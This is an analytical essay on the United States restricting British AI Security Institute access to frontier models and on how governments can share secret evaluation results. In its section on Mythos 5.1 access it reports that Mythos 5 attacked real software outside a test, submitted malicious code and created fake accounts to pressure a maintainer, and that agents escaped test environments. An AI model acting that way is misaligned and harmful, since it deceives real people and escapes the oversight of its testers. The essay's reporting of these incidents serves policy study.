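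The block came too late to stop the first British tests. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been among the few bodies to receive the two models before launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another speaker in the debate complained that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. British officials could now see that Washington had a legal power to cut off a model and how fast it could do so, and a company that received a polite request in September would have known this too.

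### Mythos 5.1 and the director's letter

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September and offered it only to approved partners. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that UK AISI had not received it for testing, although comparable American organisations had. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Unnamed British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

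Henry de Zoete, who had replaced Adam Beaumont as the institute's director, confirmed the gap in a September letter to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The committee was already impatient with him. On 7 September its chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had complained that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. Byrne wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and work, and did not mention Mythos 5.1.

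De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express. He pointed out that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, including Astra. Mint reports that he wrote that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models" that represent jumps in ability across the industry. He chose his words carefully, since a range of models need not include the most powerful one.

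The letter is the firmest evidence that Britain lost access to something, because a named official wrote it to Parliament about his own institute. It also suggests that nobody had singled Britain out, but it does not establish why Anthropic kept the model in the United States. Bloomberg had reported that the company gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit.

### The White House request

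Politico gave a possible reason on 24 September, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Sean Cairncross, who heads the office, was reportedly among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing in June. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that an unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. The senior American official who gave Politico the reasons was also unnamed.

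The American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. This is compatible with the claim about policy if American testers had gone first. Britain could then still test a model before the public got it, provided that the developer left enough time between the American review and the launch. UK AISI once estimated that its basic tests and report would take one to two weeks. If a developer launches a model the day after the American review, a rule that American testers go first has the same effect as a ban on British testing before release.

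It is also unclear which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. Neither company answered Kelly's questions before publication. If Kelly is right, the models were already out when the request became public, and UK AISI would mainly have missed the chance to report problems in time for the developers to fix them.

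Some later accounts attribute the gap over Mythos 5.1 to the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the request "led Anthropic to stop UK officials" from reviewing the model. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. The model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and the date of the request is not public. But Anthropic's announcement suggests that the government had some say, because it says the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access.

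### The reversal in October

On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Narayan said in London the next day that Britain had been working with the US government so that the institute could "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. He said the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", and that a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk.

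Narayan's word "retain" does not fit access that Britain had lost and regained. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, and his wording let him announce good news without confirming it. His example, Argon, was also less conclusive than it sounded, because it is a Google model and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. However, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the *Telegraph* listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models Britain could test again, so the restriction may have been wider than Politico reported.

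The evidence for the main claims varies considerably.

| Claim | Who has said so |
|---|---|
| The US blocked foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Anthropic, and Lutnick in a letter ending the block |
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch | De Zoete, in a letter to Parliament |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US test first | Unnamed American and British officials |
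| The aim was to secure American systems first | One unnamed American official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Press reports; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The White House withdrew the request | The *Telegraph*; Narayan confirmed only that Britain had access |
| UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | Narayan, in a speech |
| UK AISI later received Mythos 5.1 | Nobody, publicly |

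### Access after the reversal

The best sign that access really resumed came on 1 December, when UK AISI published tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This normally requires the developer's help, so OpenAI was evidently cooperating. The tests are weaker evidence that AISI had access before release, because a developer can also supply a version without these safeguards after launch.

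The new test, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. The designers tried to leave no route for an attacker, whereas in earlier tests of this kind they had planted one. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

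GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run of UK AISI's cybersecurity test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two models devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute had spent five months preparing the test and that a model solved it on its first use.

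UK AISI published a long list of caveats to this result. The network was small and had no human defenders. Some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But a larger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned that the test did not show AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The published report describes the safeguards, the starting position and the faults in the test, so a foreign government could draw much the same conclusion from it.

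It is less clear whether Anthropic has given British testers access to Mythos 5.1. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published an analysis of how the previous model, Mythos 5, behaved in a British test in July. During the test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real software outside the simulation. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the software's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models, but by early December neither the institute nor Anthropic had announced that British testers had access to Mythos 5.1.

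### Securing American systems first

The American reason makes sense up to a point. If a new model could find unknown flaws in the software that runs a power station, the US government would want to run it on American power stations and repair what it found before anyone else could use it. The model, or a list of the flaws it found, could also leak from each additional organisation with access.

The companies may be the weakest point in the models' security. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told the *Guardian* in October that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. Anthropic had also given Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations. If Irving is right, keeping the model from one allied government laboratory removed only a small part of the risk.

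UK AISI's security might have given Washington a better argument. In the July incident, the institute's test environment failed to keep agents away from real people. UK AISI found the problem in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, and on 1 October it described changes it had made to the environment. The reversal came ten days later. However, no official is known to have linked the incident to the request, and agents had also escaped from American companies' tests that summer.

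Delay also puts the country that waits at risk. If the American review finds a flaw in a widely used program and the manufacturer repairs it everywhere, British hospitals benefit too. But the review does not help with weaknesses in how a particular British network is set up, because only someone with access to both the network and the model can look for them.

The length of the wait also matters. Executive Order 14409 gives the US government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. If the length of hacking task a model can manage doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 16% in 30 days (2^(30/143) ≈ 1.16, taking 4.7 months as 143 days). That is a modest lag on average, but progress in 2026 came in jumps. GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so a government waiting for a model like Astra would have been preparing for a considerably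 weaker attacker.

### What Britain can promise other countries

Other governments had begun to look to UK AISI because it had access to models that they did not. After the Mythos test in April, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, and spoke of working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). In May, UK AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and good practice. According to the UK government, Narayan presented the agreement as a way for "trusted partners" to stay ahead of the risks. A joint statement with Germany followed in June.

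The dispute showed the weakness of this position. Australia relied on Britain, which relied on Anthropic, which was coordinating access with the US government. If an Australian official had asked UK AISI in mid-September how dangerous Mythos 5.1 was, UK AISI could not have given an answer based on British tests. Australia had no agreement with Anthropic or the US government about British testing, and might not have known that they had stopped it.

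Narayan accepted much of this in October. When asked whether the new arrangement would last, he said that a country dependent on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was describing Britain's dependence on the United States, but an Australian or German minister could say the same about depending on Britain.

Britain had not broken a promise, though, because the published agreements cover research, evaluation methods and general cooperation and do not require it to provide a result for every new American model. Most partners also had no better source, since foreign testers could not get Mythos 5.1. British results on most leading models were still useful to an Australian official, as long as Britain said which models it had not tested. De Zoete's letter disclosed that Britain had not tested Mythos 5.1, but only after the press had reported it.

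### Explaining the request and its withdrawal

The models' new abilities best explain the timing. The Trump administration had favoured American interests since January 2025, and both institutes had taken on security remits by that June. Yet no request like this was reported until 2026, after models appeared that could carry out long attacks by themselves. The June block also arose from fear that people could misuse a model's hacking skills. But the same abilities cannot explain why Washington relented, because nobody had reason to think the models had become less dangerous by October, and the December tests suggest the opposite.

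If the American reviews had simply finished, ordinary security practice would explain both the request and its end. Governments often repair their own systems before they tell allies about a weakness, then resume sharing when the repairs are done. On this reading, the October "reversal" was the second half of the policy that the American official had described, and Narayan took credit for something that was going to happen anyway. But both the *Telegraph* and Bloomberg described a change of policy, not the end of a review, which counts against this reading. Neither the American nor the British government has published anything that would settle the matter.

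"America First" explains which organisations had to wait. The American official cited both the companies' nationality and the need to secure American systems. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations while UK AISI, a British government laboratory with years of experience testing its models, went without, which is hard to justify by risk alone. Still, the request does not look like simple protectionism, because UK AISI sells nothing and shutting it out brought American companies no obvious commercial gain.

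A preference for American organisations also fits the withdrawal better than a fixed security rule, because politicians can make an exception to a preference when a friendly government asks. The United States gave up little by letting the British test again. The White House was also becoming more open to oversight in general, since its new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Most likely, fear of the models' hacking skills prompted the request, a preference for Americans put Britain behind private American companies, and British lobbying then improved its position.

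The security turn played a smaller part in this dispute than the institutes' names suggest. UK AISI's security remit did not protect it from exclusion, and there is no sign that the remit caused the exclusion. A White House security office now had a say in which foreign testers received a model, whereas in 2024 American developers had largely made that choice themselves. The next powerful American model will be a better test of the October change than Narayan's speech. If UK AISI receives it at the same time as its American counterpart, Washington has dropped the rule that Americans test first. If UK AISI has to wait for an American review, the rule remains and Britain has only secured access after that review.

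## How a government can use a foreign result it may not fully see

UK AISI published its December tests of OpenAI's models with scores, settings and a list of faults, while the NSA keeps both its hacking benchmark and its threshold secret. Much of what governments tell each other about dangerous models will fall between the two. Whether a partly secret result is useful depends on which details the sender includes and whether the recipient wants to give advice or issue an order.

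### A hypothetical result, released in three forms

Suppose State A tests whether a new model can break into a simulated hospital network, and treats a success rate of 20% or more as dangerous. The model succeeds in 6 of 40 attempts, which is 15%, so State A reports that the model is "below threshold". State B, an ally, has to decide whether to order urgent repairs to its own hospitals' software.

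With the full data, State B can calculate the uncertainty. For a success rate p in n attempts, the ends of the 95% Wilson interval are (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z is 1.96. Here the interval is about 7% to 29%, so the true rate could plausibly be above 20%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed 6 or fewer times in about 29% of such tests. State A has described the score accurately, but the test does not show that the model's true success rate is below the threshold.

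State A could also release a redacted summary that gives only the score and the threshold, or only the verdict. The table shows what each version leaves unanswered.

| What State A releases | Results that would fit it | Top of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 6 successes in 40 attempts | 29% |
| "15%, against a threshold of 20%" | 6 in 40, 60 in 400, and others | 29% for 40 attempts, 19% for 400 |
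| "Below threshold" | 0 to 7 in 40, and others | 9% to 32% for 40 attempts |

The summary looks reassuring because the score is five points below the threshold. State B could be fairly confident that the model's true score was below 20% if State A made 400 attempts, but not if it made 40. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of attempts, so State A gains little by deleting it along with the tasks.

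If State B receives only the verdict, it does not know that State A's threshold is 20%. State B's hospitals may run older software, which could make even a 10% success rate a serious problem. State B could see from the full data that the model had scored above State B's own threshold, whereas a verdict based on State A's threshold could lead it to conclude the opposite.

With the full data, State B can also add its own evidence. If it repeated the test with the same tasks and settings and got 11 successes in 40 attempts, the combined rate would be 17 in 80, or 21%, with an interval of 14% to 31%. Neither state would then have good grounds for calling the model safe. At a measured rate of 15%, ruling out a true rate of 20% would take roughly 250 attempts.

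### Why a regulator needs more than an adviser does

If State B's cyber agency wrongly tells hospitals to install updates early, the mistake wastes some staff time, so the agency can reasonably give that advice on weak evidence, including a warning without supporting details from an ally it trusts. A regulator that takes a model off the market, however, has to explain its decision to the company, and perhaps to a court.

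The European Union has the clearest rules on this. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's obligations on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Commission's powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

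*Article 92* of the law, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's site, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. When the Commission asks for access, it has to give its legal basis, purpose and reasons.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including the model weights and source code. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the testers do. This would help the AI Office use secret test questions without leaving the company a copy.

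Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can get every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts acting for the company can normally read the whole file without redactions, provided they do not pass on what they read. The Commission can keep a document from them only in exceptional circumstances, when the harm to whoever supplied it would outweigh its importance for the company's defence.

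Model providers have similar protection against orders to restrict or withdraw a model. The act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives them the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety. That regulation requires an authority to state the exact grounds for its decision and normally to hear the company first.

### Could the Commission rely on a classified foreign finding?

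Suppose the NSA gave the Commission a classified report that a model on sale in Europe could attack hospitals by itself. The Commission could hardly fine the developer based mainly on that report. Under the 2026 regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for such proceedings agrees that the company's side may get access to them. An agency that insists on controlling who sees its information is unlikely to agree to this.

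If the Commission used the exception to withhold the report, the company would have to answer evidence that nobody on its side had seen. EU judges have objected to such secrecy before. In 2008, an EU court annulled a decision to keep the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, on the EU's terrorist list, partly because France would not show even the judges some of the information behind it. That case concerned frozen assets, not product rules, but an AI company would cite it.

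The report would also prove only part of the case. The Commission would still have to show that the developer had failed in a duty, for example by not properly assessing or reducing the risk, because making a model that is good at hacking does not in itself break the AI Act.

A secret finding would be much more useful as the start of an investigation. The AI Office could use it to decide which model to examine and which ability to test, then run its own evaluation and base its reasons on results it can show the company. The right to see the file does not cover the Commission's internal documents or authorities' correspondence, so the original warning might stay secret as long as the Commission did not rely on it as evidence.

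The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the danger is urgent and there appears to be an infringement. An American warning might carry more weight at this stage because the Commission needs less proof. The Commission would still need signs of an infringement, and the company could challenge the order in court.

The EU may also lack the power to test the models for which it most needs foreign results. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, although Stan describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. If a developer offers a model only to American partners, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos 5.1, the AI Office may have no right to test it.

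Martino Lena points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as choices. This would remain true even if the AI Office had full access. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without requiring any particular one. Governments make the same kinds of choices. State A chose a threshold of 20% and stopped after 40 attempts, and it could disclose both facts without revealing any tasks.

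### A precedent in IT security

Governments already accept each other's security tests for some products. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries recognise certificates for products such as firewalls and operating systems. These countries include every country in the Network except Kenya.

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, a manufacturer has its product tested by an approved laboratory in one member country. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. The other members treat that certificate much as they would their own, without repeating the tests. The AI institutes have never accepted each other's results this fully.

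The members can do this because they also check each other's certification bodies. Before a country issues certificates that others recognise, experts from other members observe its certification body at work, and they return periodically. A country can also take part only as a user of certificates, as Britain has since it stopped issuing its own in 2019.

The standard has seven assurance levels, from basic testing at level 1 to mathematical verification of the design at level 7. Members recognised certificates up to level 4 until 2014, when they lowered the general limit to level 2. They kept level 4 only for evaluations based on a "collaborative protection profile", a shared set of requirements and test steps for one type of product. Governments, laboratories and manufacturers write these profiles together.

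The main reason was that evaluations at the higher levels depend more on the evaluator's judgement, for instance about where to look for vulnerabilities, so a level 4 certificate from one country did not necessarily mean the same as one from another. Evaluations could also take so long that the product was nearly obsolete by the time it was certified. The members wanted comparable, reproducible and affordable results, and they recognised deeper tests only where they had agreed on how to do them.

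For AI, this suggests starting with automated tests on public tasks, where institutes can write down every step. Red teaming and uplift studies depend much more on who runs them, so they correspond to the levels that members generally stopped recognising. The 2014 change also shows that governments can accept fewer of each other's results for technical reasons, without a quarrel or a new security remit. A smaller European agreement recognised higher levels for smart cards and similar devices, so a few states with a narrow task may be able to go further than a large group.

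Under the arrangement's national-security exception, a member may refuse to recognise a certificate when it plans to use the product to protect classified information, but only for that use. The American defence department could therefore reject a French certificate for a firewall on a secret network, while a civilian agency accepted it for an ordinary office. Even after decades of cooperation, states have kept the right to run their own tests on products that protect their secrets.

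The parallel with AI is weaker in other ways. Manufacturers want a certificate because it helps them sell a product, whereas a developer has little to gain from a finding that its model can attack hospitals. A Common Criteria evaluation checks whether a product does what its maker claims, but a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to find the worst a model can do, which testers may miss. The reports behind certificates are also public. The exception covers secret uses of a product, not secret test results, so it doesn't show how to handle a classified finding.

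### Four ways to pass on a secret result

State A could write a summary for release. Intelligence agencies often do this by putting a version of the text that more people may read below a "tear line". The American nuclear agency's list of warning signs for Anthropic's classifier served a similar purpose. A good summary of the hypothetical test would add only a few details to the verdict: 6 successes in 40 attempts, safeguards off, a threshold of 20%, and a rough description of the attacker the tasks imitate.

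State B would still not see the tasks and transcripts, so it could not judge the test's quality. It would also depend on what State A chose to include. The two states could limit this dependence by agreeing on a standard form in advance, so that an official could not quietly leave out an inconvenient number of attempts. An unclassified summary also suits a regulator better than the other routes to a secret result, because the Commission could put it in its file and show it to the company. It would probably not be enough by itself to justify a fine.

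State B could instead send an evaluator with security clearance to read the full report or watch the test. The evaluator could notice if the tasks were too easy or the testers had barely tried to draw out the model's abilities, but might be allowed to tell ministers little more than "I agree with the finding". That second opinion, from someone who works for them, would be useful to an adviser, but it would not give a regulator any reasons it could publish.

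Few countries could use this route. The Five Eyes have the necessary habits and agreements, but even they would face tighter limits on nuclear findings, since only Britain has anything like the 1958 agreement. State A could also withdraw its permission at any time.

Third, the states could share their methods and test the model separately. State B would then have its own results, which it could explain to a company or publish. It could also test things that State A cannot. According to UK AISI's account of the Network's 2026 essays, Singapore's institute has written about the difference between testing a model and testing the whole system in which people use it. A hospital's booking assistant may have access to patient records and internal passwords, so State B might find a danger in its own hospitals that a test of the model alone would miss.

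The Network's guidance already supports this approach, at least for automated tests. State B loses everything it would have learned from State A's classified tasks. State B also needs money, specialists and the model itself, and the dispute over British access showed that a developer may withhold the model at another government's request. The EU is better placed to get access to models on its market, because it can fine a company that refuses.

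The fourth route is to compute an answer from data the recipient never sees. CAISI's work with OpenMined concerns such methods, and NIST's *Announcement* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for keeping data, models or test questions confidential.

OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets an outside researcher write a program using made-up sample data and send it to the owner of the real data. The owner reviews the program, runs it on its own computers and returns only the result. State B could send a program that counts the successes in State A's records, calculates the interval and compares it with State B's limit of 10%, and would get the result without reading any of the tasks.

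Letting State B query State A's hidden data protects secrets much better than handing over a report, and it leaves State A less control over how State B interprets the data. But State B can't learn from a count of successes whether the tasks were realistic or whether State A's records are complete. Every answer also reveals something about the hidden data, so State A would have to limit the number of questions. If State B could ask about each task separately, it might gradually work out what the tasks were.

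It is too early for governments to rely on this with each other. NIST says the research could help measure, for example, workforce or productivity uplift, and its announcement does not mention foreign governments.

For most states, the best option looks like a standard summary of the foreign result combined with their own test on open tasks. They would learn from the summary what to look for and how confident the sender is, and their own test would give them a result they can explain. A few close allies could learn more by using evaluators with security clearances.

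### What other governments did in 2026

The EU began gathering its own evidence. On 29 August, less than four weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. In one set, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers about security, monitoring and independent external evaluations of their models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation.

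By mid-October, incidents at AI companies had led to the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Hungary proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies. These teams could see how a result was produced, which would make the EU less dependent on American or British reports, but American companies might not let them in.

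Canada moved closer to Britain in October, when the two governments renewed their 2024 partnership in a statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. They plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", hold regular exchanges on model capabilities and methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This would give Canadian officials a better chance than most other foreign officials of seeing the details behind a British finding.

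In the statement, Canada and Britain also say they want to develop interoperable standards so that appropriate security practices can gain recognition and spread. They did not agree to recognise each other's test results. This could be an early step towards doing so, because Common Criteria recognition also depends on a shared standard.

The security turn helped this partnership in one respect, because Canada and Britain could build on an intelligence relationship that already had rules for handling secrets. Closer sharing within the Five Eyes may also widen the gap between its members and the rest of the Network.

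Japan worked mainly through larger groups such as the G7, whose digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and agreed to hold further discussions on "a mutual understanding of AI risk assessment frameworks", according to DSIT's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. The ministers also wanted to stay ahead of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological capabilities. The agreement to keep talking is modest, but it concerns the right problem, because State B cannot interpret "below threshold" unless it understands how State A assesses risk. Japan's own AI law, passed in 2025, relies on companies' cooperation and has no fines, so Japan can use a foreign warning mainly to advise them.

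On 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders endorsed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists among them the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders called for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and for trusted evaluation capabilities to be available to countries in every region. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

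Such an institution might help countries that have neither a large testing institute nor an intelligence channel. But the call is not binding, and the leaders left the thresholds and testing rules for later negotiation. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. A UN body would struggle to verify claims about leading models without the cooperation of the United States and China, which make most of them.

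Several of the same governments had recently endorsed a quite different approach at a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, where every member backed the "Carolina Principles", an American text that favours sector-specific rules and advises against new regulatory bodies for AI. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that even China and Russia agreed. The principles are not binding either. A government could support both texts by arguing that an international testing body would not be a regulator, although the United States might disagree.

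### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). He wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" (LBC). Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme" (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Two days after Burnham's speech, news came out that Washington had asked companies to keep models from British testers.

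Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact", which 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* describes as having four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
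- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also promised that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The British budget provided another £500 million for cyber defence, protecting public services and testing advanced AI. Downing Street did not say how much of this would go to UK AISI.

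Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at the summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He plans to seek it before introducing a dedicated AI law in Britain, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Britain will therefore ask other governments to support independent checks on developers before it has a dedicated law requiring such checks.

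The compact needs American and Chinese support, according to a *Politico* analysis summarised in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions suggested building something like a "coalition of the willing". Another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. *Politico* expected Britain to begin private talks rather than make any major move in Miami, where G20 leaders were due to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles.

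Britain might find some support in the industry. OpenAI has proposed that AI institutes and other technical bodies agree on common ways to measure capabilities, oversee automated research and grade incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the plan would use existing networks of countries including Japan, Canada, Britain and India. Developers benefit from common measurements because they have fewer different tests to satisfy. But OpenAI wants the United States to lead, and the proposed standards would not automatically bring licences or mandatory reviews before release.

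None of the four British guardrails commits a government to share its test results or accept another government's. The third comes closest, because governments would first have to agree on who counts as an independent expert and what that expert may see. Britain could add a modest rule that any finding shared between governments must include the number of attempts, the threshold and the state of the safeguards. The United States could follow this rule without revealing its tasks, though it would have to disclose its secret thresholds, at least to allies. If the United States refused, Britain could still adopt the rule with Canada, Japan and the EU for their own results.
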